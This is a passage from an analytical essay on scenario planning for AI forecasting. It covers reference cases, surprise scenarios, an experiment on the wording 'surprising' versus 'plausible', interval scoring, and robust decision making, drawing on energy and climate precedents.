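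Even a reference case built from the public's expectations would be a surprise scenario to many economists. Sacher and colleagues calculated the economic growth in 2030 implied by people's survey answers. *Anthropic 内部调查*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the medians as 5.4 per cent for US adults and 17.1 per cent for Anthropic staff. The US economy grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, so the public's answers imply that the growth rate will more than double within five years, though few of the adults would probably have named 5.4 per cent if asked directly.

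Opinion does converge on some points. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025, and again in 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level, comparable with electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Superforecasters moved towards the same answer from the lower level of "technology of the decade". So there is something like a conventional wisdom that AI will matter about as much as electricity did and will arrive sooner than people used to think, but there is no such agreement on the date, which a reference case needs.

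We cannot yet choose whose dates to use based on past accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no significant difference in accuracy for that year between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public were much too slow, experts were somewhat too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. Todd's own figures, which he had published as a continuation of the trend, were also too slow. This is good evidence that the cautious groups have underestimated recent progress, but it covers only 18 months, while the disagreement is about decades.

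### Building a reference without a consensus

One remedy is to write a reference case for each school of thought. Sarma and colleagues describe three. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas and expect it sometime from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the technology, but they expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

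This would satisfy Wack's condition that managers should find their own outlook somewhere in the set. It would also represent the disagreement more honestly than a median that falls between camps. But together the three references cover almost everything from AGI in 2028 to an economy that has barely changed by 2045, which leaves little room for a surprise about timing. The surprise scenarios would have to differ from all three in kind, for instance by including a war over chip factories or a general refusal to use AI in medicine.

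Dividing people into schools also captures only part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which remains however people are grouped.

Authors could also fix the reference case by a published rule and reissue it on a schedule, as the EIA does. For example, every January and July they might extend the average growth of the past two years for four more. Nobody would have to believe the result, but authors could not adjust it to make a favourite scenario look more or less extreme, and the difference between two editions would show how unstable the trend was.

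AI reports and forecasts have been hard to publish on schedule, however. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 was followed by two extra updates that autumn because, as Sarma and colleagues recount, capabilities were advancing faster than an annual report could follow. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey. The AI Futures Project revises its timelines regularly, but its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) came out late and with a changed model, so part of any shift in the dates reflects the new method. A fixed rule would prevent that, but forecasters would have to keep using their method even if they knew it was out of date.

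Surveys are an awkward basis for such a rule, even when they are prompt. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute asked its panel what percentage of members would choose each description at the end of 2030, then presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If every member were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the average would be 23 per cent even though nobody expected "rapid" to be the most common choice. A rule based on measurements, such as test results or sales, is safer than one based on panel members' predictions of each other's opinions.

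The most modest remedy is to write a reference case only for inputs, mainly computing power, and not for capability. IIASA did something similar when it supplied figures for population and energy and left the environmental effects to others. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, a long and fairly regular trend by the standards of AI. Over four years, those rates compound to growth of between 256-fold and about 1,300-fold. This fivefold range is wide, but far narrower than the range of the time-horizon projections.

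Inputs to AI, such as investment, can also surprise forecasters. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected global private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly index, gives $285.9 billion for the United States alone in 2025. The two series may not match exactly, but investment appears to have passed the experts' 2030 figure in 2025.

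A larger difficulty is that computing power alone does not determine what a model can do. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought that data, funding, algorithms, researchers' effort and cheaper computing had all contributed substantially to progress. A health ministry planning for radiology cannot use a projection of computing power until someone converts it into a forecast of working hospital systems, and the schools disagree about how to do that.

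The remedies work better together. A study could publish one projection of computing power, set by a fixed rule and reissued every six months, and ask each school what capability and adoption it would expect from that amount of computing. The ministry would still have three reference cases for radiology, but all three would start from the same projection, so any differences would come from beliefs about what computing power can do and how fast hospitals will change.

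## What counts as a surprise

Toth and colleagues call a development surprising if it falls far outside the range of conventional projections or differs from them in kind. The Big Load scenario is far outside the range because it has 20 billion people, while the highest conventional studies stopped at about 15 billion. The Rurban Arcadian Drift scenario differs in kind because money and trade collapse, which happens in no variant of the conventional studies.

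The test of size works only where conventional projections are fairly close together. In the projection of AI time horizons to 2030, the high variant is 4,096 times the low one, so almost any figure a scenario writer might pick falls between them. Surprises about AI capability will more often have to differ in kind. One example is a world where AI systems can do year-long tasks, but almost nobody lets them because courts hold users liable for every mistake.

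### Brooks's three types

Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who worked on science policy, described three types of surprise in a 1986 essay for IIASA's environment programme, and the recent history of AI includes all of them. *Surprise*, a page of notes on the concept, lists them as unexpected discrete events, sharp breaks in long-term trends, and sudden political awareness of new information.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and took him back within five days. This was a discrete event that hardly anyone outside the board expected.

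The break in trend came earlier and attracted much less attention. Until about 2010, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as chips improved. Since then it has grown four- to sixfold a year. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 would have expected 32-fold growth over ten years, but growing fourfold a year for that long is about a millionfold increase.

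Politicians were late to notice the risk of losing control of advanced AI, for example. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and by 2015 specialists had published a good deal on how this might go wrong. Most governments took little notice until 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Surprises that specialists already know about are probably the easiest to look for, since a ministry can ask the specialists what worries them.

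### Variants, wild cards, worst cases and tails

Planners have several other terms for futures that depart from the expected one, and people often use them interchangeably. Suppose that in a health ministry's reference case, AI reads half of all hospital X-rays in 2030.

| Term | How the planner chooses it | Example for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| High variant | Changes an input and keeps the structure | Hospitals buy the systems faster, and AI reads 70 per cent of X-rays |
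| Wild card | Picks one unlikely event with large effects | A cyberattack disables the systems across the country for a month |
| Worst case | Looks for the greatest harm | The systems miss one type of cancer for years and nobody notices |
| Tail of a distribution | Looks for low probability on a single scale | The 1 per cent chance that AI reads more than 95 per cent of X-rays |
| Surprise scenario | Looks for distance from expectations, and adds a path | Patients buy cheap scans on the high street, and hospital X-ray departments lose most of their work |

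Three futures institutes introduced the term "wild card" in 1992. A wild card is by definition an improbable event, and it can start a surprise scenario, which is a path. The Greatpox virus, for example, starts the Rurban Arcadian Drift scenario. But a surprise scenario doesn't need a wild card. In the Big Shift scenario, Asia's rise and Europe's decline build up over decades. A surprise scenario may also be quite probable if its audience has misjudged the odds.

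Unlike a worst case, a surprise can be welcome, as cheap solar power was. A worst case can also be familiar. Hospitals have planned for long power cuts for decades, so another plan for one would not count as a surprise scenario.

The tail of a probability distribution is harder to tell apart from a surprise, since both seem to mean "unlikely". A tail requires a scale with probabilities along it, and a surprise may not fit that scale. For example, the share of hospital X-rays that AI reads is a poor scale for a future in which patients no longer go to hospitals for X-rays. Outcomes in the middle of a distribution can also surprise people. In the earlier example of medical consultations without a doctor, an outcome of nine million would match the experts' median and surprise all ten of them.

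### DeepSeek, a take-off and a stall

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and let anyone download it. A week later the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, call DeepSeek a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. They put it in the same category as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans knew in 1957 that a satellite was possible but had not expected the Soviet Union to launch one first.

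R1 would hardly stand out on a chart of the world's best AI capability, because OpenAI had shown a comparable model months earlier. Its low cost was also roughly in line with how fast costs had been falling. DeepSeek had published the model on which it built R1, along with a figure for its training cost, in December 2024, so specialists who followed Chinese laboratories were much less surprised than investors. Whether R1 passes the IIASA tests depends on the reference case. R1 barely changes a reference case that covers only the world's best capability, but it casts doubt on one in which American companies stay well ahead until 2030.

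A fast take-off seems like a surprise to forecasters who expect a steady trend, because capability would rise far above it. Many AI specialists now expect a fast take-off, so for them it belongs in the reference case and a stall would be a surprise.

The time-horizon figures show how much the size of a surprise depends on the audience. Suppose that in 2030 the best AI system still completes only three-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Anyone who expected the horizon to double every six months from May 2026 would have overestimated it by a factor of 256. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, who expected about eight hours by then, would have overestimated it by a factor of less than three. If the horizon instead reaches 768 hours, the six-month doubling is exactly right and the median expert's forecast is too low by a factor of 96. A stall might surprise British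 civil servants less than most people, since two of the five scenarios in their government's 2026 set already include a slowdown.

A scenario is a surprise only relative to a stated reference and audience. Its author should be able to say whom it would surprise and what those people expected instead. *A future of surprises* (2002), a chapter on sustainable development, similarly argues that people who see the world differently expect different things, and that a surprise can change how they see it. The reference also needs a date, because an audience may revise its expectations after each surprise.

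*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) applies this idea in software that generates scenarios. The user must enter a "conventional outcome", and a story counts as challenging only if it ends differently. In the paper's simplified model of Shell's position in 1972, the conventional outcome is a united oil cartel and a peaceful Middle East. If Shell had expected the cartel to split, a story in which it held together would have been the challenging one.

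### Surprises that are already on paper

An event can still count as a surprise after somebody has written it down. *Clues, Cues and Complexity*, a paper on surprises in organisations, includes expected events that take unexpected shapes. The Union of International Associations, which publishes an encyclopedia of world problems, says in its entry on surprises that an event's location and timing may be all that surprises people. The same entry also describes surprises as beyond human capacity to predict by definition, which, taken literally, would make "surprise scenario" a contradiction in terms.

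In a more practical definition from 1984, quoted in *Surprise*, the economist Neil Kay called an event surprising if nobody anticipated it or if people thought it so unlikely that they effectively ignored it. People can easily ignore published warnings. Langan Riekhof and Lin mention that decision makers received many warnings of a global pandemic before COVID-19 but were busy with current events.

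In the summer of 1985, the group reviewing energy projections for the IIASA study drew up a short list of possible surprises. One was another nuclear accident like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Chernobyl accident the following April still shocked the world. Another was that important countries would try "the Lovins way", named after Amory Lovins, an American who argued that rich societies could live well on much less energy. This was close to what happened in rich countries, but readers who looked only at the finished scenarios would have missed the possibility.

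Part of the objection still holds. If an audience takes a surprise scenario seriously enough to plan for it, the scenario has served its purpose and no longer surprises them, so the next edition of the set needs a new one. A list also can't include events nobody has thought of. Risk analysts sometimes add a category called "other" to cover them, but Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that people who admit unknown outcomes exist can still be surprised by them. They ran an experiment to test whether a single word in the instructions would help people imagine more of these outcomes in advance.

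### Asking for "surprising" values

The experiment concerned "intuitive logics", a common form of scenario planning. Participants in this kind of planning draw diagrams of causes and effects, then choose the two groups of causes that seem most uncertain and important. They give each group two extreme outcomes and combine these into four scenarios. The standard instructions are to choose the most extreme outcomes that are "still plausible". Advocates of the method think that people asked for plausible outcomes will look beyond what they consider probable, but Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that they do not.

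The participants, recruited online in September 2021, were all native English speakers with a degree or similar qualification. After exclusions for incoherent answers and failed attention checks, 264 remained. Each studied diagrams of what might affect COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. They also saw the August 2021 figures of 2,989 deaths in the month and a house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the house price in August 2022.

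About a third of the participants were asked for "surprising" values, a third for "plausible" ones and a third for "probable" ones. Each person saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex diagram for the other, because the researchers thought seeing more causes might lead people to give wider ranges. The main measure was the gap between a person's high and low values.

| Word in the question | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
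|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

The figures are the average gaps in each group. Whether the diagram was simple or complex made no significant difference, so the researchers compared the three words across both. They reported effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

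| Comparison of ranges | Deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising and plausible | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Surprising and probable | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Plausible and probable | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.27 |

Participants given the word "surprising" produced wider ranges on both topics than those given "plausible" or "probable". "Plausible" led to slightly wider ranges than "probable", but only for house prices. In a final questionnaire, participants rated eleven statements about the word they had been given. Their answers clearly separated surprise from the other two, but some people hardly distinguished plausible from probable.

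The evidence is much stronger for house prices than for deaths. In the group with the average gap of 39,935 deaths, the standard deviation was about three times the average, so a few enormous answers probably account for much of that average. With the complex diagram, "plausible" even gave a slightly wider range than "surprising". The significance tests were also one-sided, so they could detect differences only in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, the differences between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths and between "plausible" and "probable" for house prices would both narrowly miss the usual threshold.

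The experiment also differed from the practice it was testing. Participants in real exercises are asked for the *most extreme* outcomes that are still plausible, but those in the experiment were asked only for "a plausible high value" or "a plausible low value". Asking for the most extreme values might well have widened the ranges. The experiment's participants were also not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a group in a real exercise can work together for several days.

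People can be expected to go further when asked to be surprising. Asking for "plausible" scenarios added little beyond asking for "probable" ones, which is the more useful finding because so many scenario exercises rely on the word "plausible".

The experiment does not show that wider ranges are more often right, because Derbyshire and colleagues did not compare the answers with what happened. For house prices, the extra width was unnecessary on average. The narrowest of the six average ranges, from people who gave "probable" values after seeing the simple diagram, was £232,517 to £298,930, which only just included the official August 2022 figure of about £296,000. One outcome proves very little, and a year with a crash might have favoured the wider ranges. But any range can be made wide enough to include the truth, and a range that is too wide doesn't help anyone plan.

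### Continuity bias

Cautious wording is only one reason scenarios stay close to the present. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) argues that global environmental scenarios have a "continuity bias", meaning that they tend to assume smooth change within a stable structure. Its main evidence is the history of these studies. The emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel published in 2000 explicitly left out surprises and disasters. Some researchers urged that the next generation of scenarios include radical political change and faster technological change, but this had little effect on the numbers. An exception was the Global Scenario Group of the 1990s, which paired conventional futures with others in which societies broke down or transformed themselves.

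The article attributes the problem partly to scientists, who dislike claims they cannot support with strong evidence, and to governments, which tend to remove anything awkward from reports they must agree on. The models' fixed equations also contribute, as they did in the 1980s. In 1986, Brooks had noted another reason, the hope that surprises would average out over a long period and leave a smooth trend.

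The charge is fair for most of the numbers. But the article goes too far when it calls continuity arguably the least plausible future of all. Fifty years into the IIASA reference scenario, surprises had roughly averaged out in its totals for energy and population, though its projections for individual regions were less accurate.

A bias towards continuity could make AI forecasts too high or too low. A forecaster can predict an extraordinary 2030 just by assuming that a trend of doubling every few months continues. A stall would then be the discontinuity, and a writer looking for dramatic futures may neglect it.

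### Producing a more varied set

The simplest remedy is to change when a team introduces surprises. *Dealing with surprises in environmental scenarios* (Toth, 2008) describes two basic approaches. A team can write a surprise-free scenario, then add surprises at the end to see which parts still hold. Researchers have done this to standard climate scenarios, adding a pandemic and the collapse of the internet. Or the team can choose the surprises first, build scenarios around them and check at the end whether the results are plausible, much as the workshop outside Stockholm did in 1986. Toth thought most teams would do best to introduce surprises throughout the writing.

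The experiment with three words gives some support to choosing surprises before testing whether they are plausible. If "plausible" keeps people close to what they think probable, a team that applies the test at the start may never consider futures far from what it expects. Applying the test at the end removes only the scenarios that nobody can make believable.

Software can search more combinations than people have time for in a workshop. Some programs look for combinations of causes that fit together, but they produce only a final state, not the events that lead to it. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor generates many sequences of events, scores them by estimated likelihood and groups similar ones into scenarios. Researchers have also asked language models to write scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that these scenarios often contradict themselves, though this criticism may soon be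 out of date as the models improve.

Polyscene, their own program, does not rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage in the search. The user lists the actors, their aims, the possible events and the conditions each event requires, and sets a limit on the number of events in a story. The program then looks for every final outcome reachable within that limit and returns one story for each. It rejects stories in which actors do things that serve none of their aims, stories whose events are unconnected, and stories that leave the user's main concerns unchanged.

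The researchers tested the program on relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries can be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight stories, in which five of the 15 pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the following five years, and each appeared at the end of one of the stories. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about once in 45 attempts. In a second test, on shipping routes, the stories for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. They missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

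These results are encouraging, but random choice is easy to beat, since anyone who followed the news in 2021 knew which countries were hostile to each other. The researchers also chose the countries and the permitted events after the wars had happened, and hindsight may have influenced those choices. The program can only combine events that its user has described, so it could not have produced Greatpox if nobody had listed an escaped laboratory virus.

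## What it means to bound a forecast

When people say that a varied set of scenarios "bounds" a forecast, they can mean at least four things. Suppose a health ministry wants to bound the share of hospital X-rays that AI will read in 2030.

| Kind of bound | Example | What would show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected range | The share will be between 20 and 80 per cent | A share outside the range |
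| Probability interval | There is an 80 per cent chance of a share between 30 and 70 per cent | Over many such forecasts, far more or far fewer than a fifth of outcomes outside |
| Hard limit | The share cannot exceed 85 per cent, because the other scanners cannot run AI software | A mistake about the scanners |
| Planning range | The plan for training radiologists must work at any share from 10 to 90 per cent | A share inside the range at which the plan fails |

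Hard limits come from physical or economic constraints. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends them for the distant future in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*. He would run a detailed model only for as long as its assumptions hold, then switch to a simpler one, and finally rely on principles such as the conservation of energy. An economic constraint can limit prices. If hospitals can pay a radiologist £10 to read an X-ray, an AI supplier will struggle to charge much more for the same work. Hard limits are dependable but often too loose for planning. For example, it does not help the ministry to know that AI will read at most 100 per cent of X-rays.

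Without further assumptions, a set of scenarios gives only a planning range, in the form of a list of particular futures in which to test a plan. A plan that works at 10 and 80 per cent might still fail at 40, for instance because hospitals would have to pay for a full X-ray department and the new software at once. To get an expected range, the ministry must also assume that the authors thought of everything important. A probability interval requires probabilities, and a hard limit requires evidence about constraints. Scenario writers sometimes relax those constraints, as Anderberg did for farmland in the Big Load.

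### The argument from scenarios to a range

Many readers treat the highest and lowest scenarios as an expected range anyway. They assume that the reference scenario captures what will continue and that the surprise scenarios cover all the ways it could break down, so the outcome must lie somewhere among them.

Nobody knows in advance which trends will last, which is a problem for the claim about the reference scenario. In 1985, it looked reasonable to expect both world energy use and energy use per person in rich countries to keep growing. World energy use did, about as fast as in the IIASA reference scenario, but energy use per person in rich countries stopped growing. AI forecasters have a harder task because they do not agree on what the conventional trend is.

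The claim that the surprise scenarios cover the possible breaks is weaker. Climate research is a good test because its scenario sets are far larger than any for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, now collects emissions scenarios from research teams around the world, with minimal vetting and no cap on how many come from one model. Nappo finds in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that the collection still has "missing variety", meaning it represents too little of the relevant uncertainty.

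An earlier study, described in innovations-report's *Overconfidence leads to bias in climate change estimations*, found that past scenarios of carbon dioxide emissions could miss as much as 40 per cent of the range of a probabilistic projection. That projection also came from a model, so 40 per cent is not a measured failure rate. But if many climate scenarios still leave gaps, three or four surprise scenarios for AI are unlikely to cover the full range of outcomes.

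Even if the scenarios include a high enough and a low enough value of every quantity, the conclusion can still fail, because an outcome may combine those values in a way that no scenario does.

### An outcome inside both ranges

Three scenarios for 2030 each specify AI capability, on an index where the best system of 2026 scores 1, and the share of organisations that use AI heavily.

| | Capability index | Adoption |
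|---|---|---|
| Stall | 1 | 10% |
| Steady growth | 3 | 40% |
| Take-off | 10 | 80% |
| Actual outcome | 9 | 15% |

In all three scenarios adoption rises with capability, but in the outcome it hardly rises at all. Separate charts of capability and adoption would not show this mismatch, and the set would seem to have succeeded, because the outcome lies inside both ranges (9 is between 1 and 10 for capability, and 15 per cent is between 10 and 80 for adoption).

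On a graph of adoption against capability, the three scenarios are the corners of a thin triangle, and every weighted average of them lies inside it. At a capability of 9, the triangle covers only adoption between about 72 and 74 per cent, far from 15 per cent. The triangle fills about a tenth of the rectangle formed by the two ranges, so a reader who treats the rectangle as the bound is relying mostly on combinations that nobody examined.

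If capability rose towards nine times its 2026 level while adoption stayed at 15 per cent, planners who tracked only one of the two could prepare for the wrong scenario. A health ministry tracking capability would prepare for the take-off scenario and expect most hospitals to use AI. A police force tracking adoption would prepare for a stall, even though criminals might have access to the more capable systems. Strict liability laws could keep adoption low despite high capability, as could laboratories that keep their strongest models to themselves.

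Adding a scenario with high capability and low adoption would fix this example. But the number of combinations grows quickly as quantities are added. If each quantity has a high and a low value, two quantities give four combinations and ten give 1,024. Authors have to choose which combinations to write up, and it makes sense to pick those that would change the reader's decision.

### How to score an interval

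None of the three scenarios has a probability that anyone could check. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, 2013) explains that a scenario is a line through a space of possible values, and that where quantities vary continuously, the probability of hitting any exact line is zero. Regions of the space can have probabilities. For example, a forecaster could divide capability at 2 and 6, and adoption at 25 and 60 per cent, to make nine regions, three of which contain the scenarios. To assign a probability to each region, the forecaster would have to consider the one with high capability and low adoption, where the outcome fell.

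Forecasters usually give an interval for a single quantity. One test of these intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If a forecaster gives many 80 per cent intervals, about 80 per cent of the outcomes should fall inside. People generally do much worse than this. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making reports that in laboratory studies of questions such as the length of the Panama Canal, the true value fell outside people's 98 per cent intervals between 5 and 50 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 2 per cent.

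Measuring coverage takes many forecasts, preferably independent ones. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80 per cent intervals still has about a 12 per cent chance that six or fewer will contain the outcome. Forecasts about AI in 2030 are not independent, because one take-off or stall could make most of them wrong at once.

Forecasters who know nothing can still achieve the right coverage for 80 per cent intervals by making eight out of ten absurdly wide and the other two absurdly narrow. The interval score prevents this by counting width as well as misses. It equals the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster assigned to outcomes outside the interval. For an 80 per cent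 interval, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10.

Suppose one forecaster's 80 per cent interval for the share of X-rays that AI will read is 30 to 50 per cent, and another's is 10 to 80 per cent.

| Actual share | Score for 30–50 | Score for 10–80 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20 | 70 |
| 55% | 20 + (10 × 5) = 70 | 70 |
| 60% | 20 + (10 × 10) = 120 | 70 |

The narrow interval scores better if the outcome is inside it and much worse if the outcome is far outside. The multiplier of 10 also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Raising the top of an interval by one point always adds one penalty point, and removes ten if the outcome is higher still. This improves the average score only while the chance of a higher outcome exceeds 10 per cent, so forecasters do best by setting the top where they believe that chance is exactly 10 per cent.

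Scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored this way because they give no value for α. If adoption turns out to be 85 per cent, the score for the adoption range of 10 to 80 per cent depends on what the authors meant by the range. The score is 120 if they meant an 80 per cent interval, but 570 if they meant a 98 per cent interval, for which the multiplier is 100. A reader could pick a value of α, but the score would then partly measure the reader's choice.

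The US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) advises interviewers to get good intervals from experts by starting with the extremes and asking about the middle of the range later. The interviewer suggests a value slightly beyond the expert's upper limit and asks how it could come about. If the expert can explain it, the interviewer asks whether the limit should move. Some experts find it easier to name a value with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being exceeded than an absolute maximum. Some give much wider ranges when asked to include "surprises", even if the original question already covered all possible values. Participants in the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues reacted similarly to the word.

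### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate researchers argued in *Nature* in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, after the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, wanted experts to estimate the probabilities, because policy analysts needed them to judge how serious the threat was and would otherwise have to guess. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely.

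Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed stories make people overconfident, a more damaging criticism that Morgan restates in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. People judge an event partly by how easily they can imagine it, so each added detail tends to make a scenario seem more likely, even though it can't raise the scenario's probability. "AI reads half of all X-rays in 2030" is at least as probable as "after a radiologists' strike in 2028, AI reads half of all X-rays in 2030", but the strike makes the second scenario easier to picture. A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result. Morgan would replace stories with two lists, one of everything that could make a quantity high and one of everything that could make it low, and have critics revise them repeatedly.

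A surprise scenario needs a believable path from the present, but that path may persuade readers that they have seen the main way a surprise could happen, when they have seen only one of hundreds. Still, readers are likely to skip a bare list of possible surprises, and a story at least gives them specific steps to dispute.

The best-known opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios worked at Shell. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes how Shell's planners insisted on plausible scenarios and avoided estimating their likelihood. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) collects this tradition's arguments. Probabilities suggest a precision that nobody has, and they draw attention to the most likely scenario when a less likely one may present the greatest threat or opportunity. Teams can often agree that a scenario is plausible, but they rarely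 agree on its probability.

Stephen Millett favours probabilities where an organisation is comfortable with them. He worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with software from the Battelle research institute that took experts' probabilities for up to 24 factors and adjusted them for the factors' effects on one another. In his experience, managers given scenarios without probabilities drift towards the ones they like. He says that assigning probabilities forces them to look at likely but unattractive futures and to explain their judgement. Millett is not a neutral source, but Shell's history also suggests that managers do not treat scenarios equally. By the mid-1970s its planners usually presented three scenarios, and managers tended to take the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the planners normally presented two.

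In comments on a draft US government report on climate scenarios, John Robinson of the University of British Columbia objected on principle to assigning probabilities to human choices, or to scenarios that describe a goal and work backwards from it (Robinson 2006, in *Global-Change Scenarios*). He argued that calling a course of action feasible is different from calling it likely. The authors accepted his point about goals, but they could not see what "plausible" might mean except a judgement of probability, and they denied that human choice makes such judgements incoherent.

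Robinson is right that feasibility and likelihood differ. A ministry could double its training places for radiologists next year even if almost nobody expects it to. His objection is strongest for the planner's own choices, since the ministry gains little from estimating the probability of its own decision. It still has good reason to ask what other people, such as hospital managers or foreign AI developers, are likely to choose.

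Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, propose giving scenarios weights instead of probabilities, based on each scenario's relevance to the question, its technical quality and how much it adds to the others. Researchers had previously made such adjustments case by case. For example, the IPCC left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of the emissions statistics for a 2018 report because they were nearly identical. When Beath and colleagues applied their method to the latest IPCC database, models and studies with many scenarios counted for less, and the dates for reaching net-zero emissions changed.

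The same correction could matter for AI. Suppose that one group publishes four scenarios with 80 per cent adoption, and two other groups publish one each, at 20 and 40 per cent. The plain average is 63 per cent, but it falls to 47 if each group counts equally. Neither figure is a forecast, because the weights measure each scenario's usefulness as evidence rather than its likelihood. Weighting also can't account for scenarios that nobody wrote.

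The case for using probabilities is strong when a quantity is measurable and the forecaster can divide its possible values into ranges. A ministry could reasonably ask for the chance that AI will read more than 60 per cent of X-rays by 2030. The case is much weaker for a future in which patients stop going to hospitals for X-rays, because nobody can list all the alternatives to that future.

### Plans that survive many futures

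A planner can sometimes avoid the dispute by starting with the decision. Morgan suggests asking first whether a different prediction would change the decision. If not, the planner doesn't need to predict. If it would, and nobody can predict precisely enough, the planner should look for a decision that works in many futures or can proceed in stages.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND similarly recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios, and warn against optimising plans around a single date. They think governments should prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want more conditional forecasts, which estimate how the future would change if a government chose a different policy.

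Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed *robust decision making*, a procedure for applying the idea of a planning range. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recommends such methods under "deep uncertainty", where decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Analysts start with the available plans and use a computer to test each in many plausible futures. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan does badly, and for inexpensive ways to protect it. They consider probability last, asking how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.

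A small version can be done by hand. Suppose the health ministry has three plans for training radiologists and estimates the cost of training too many or too few, in millions of pounds a year.

| Plan | AI reads 10% of X-rays | AI reads 40% | AI reads 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all training places | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Halve the places | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Cut a quarter and review every two years | 30 | 10 | 35 |

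If the ministry can afford to lose at most £40 million, only the flexible plan stays within that limit in all three futures. If the middle future is ignored, keeping every place is cheaper on average than the flexible plan only when the 10 per cent future has more than about a 65 per cent chance. Halving the places is cheaper than the flexible plan only when that chance is below a third. An official who puts the chance at 40 per cent and another who puts it at 60 per cent can therefore agree on the flexible plan without settling their disagreement.

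The method depends on judgement. Lempert and colleagues say that critics should ask which models, values and plans the analysts left out. For example, all three of the ministry's plans might train too many radiologists if patients bought cheap scans on the high street. The method is also unnecessary for well-understood problems, where ordinary forecasting takes less work. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke deep uncertainty to avoid putting numbers on anything. The ministry's example partly answers this complaint because it uses probabilities, although it needs only rough ones.

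Preparing for everything is also expensive. Sarma and colleagues note that the possibility of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, while the benefits lost when projects never happen are hard to see. They favour investments that are useful on any timeline, such as expertise in testing AI systems.

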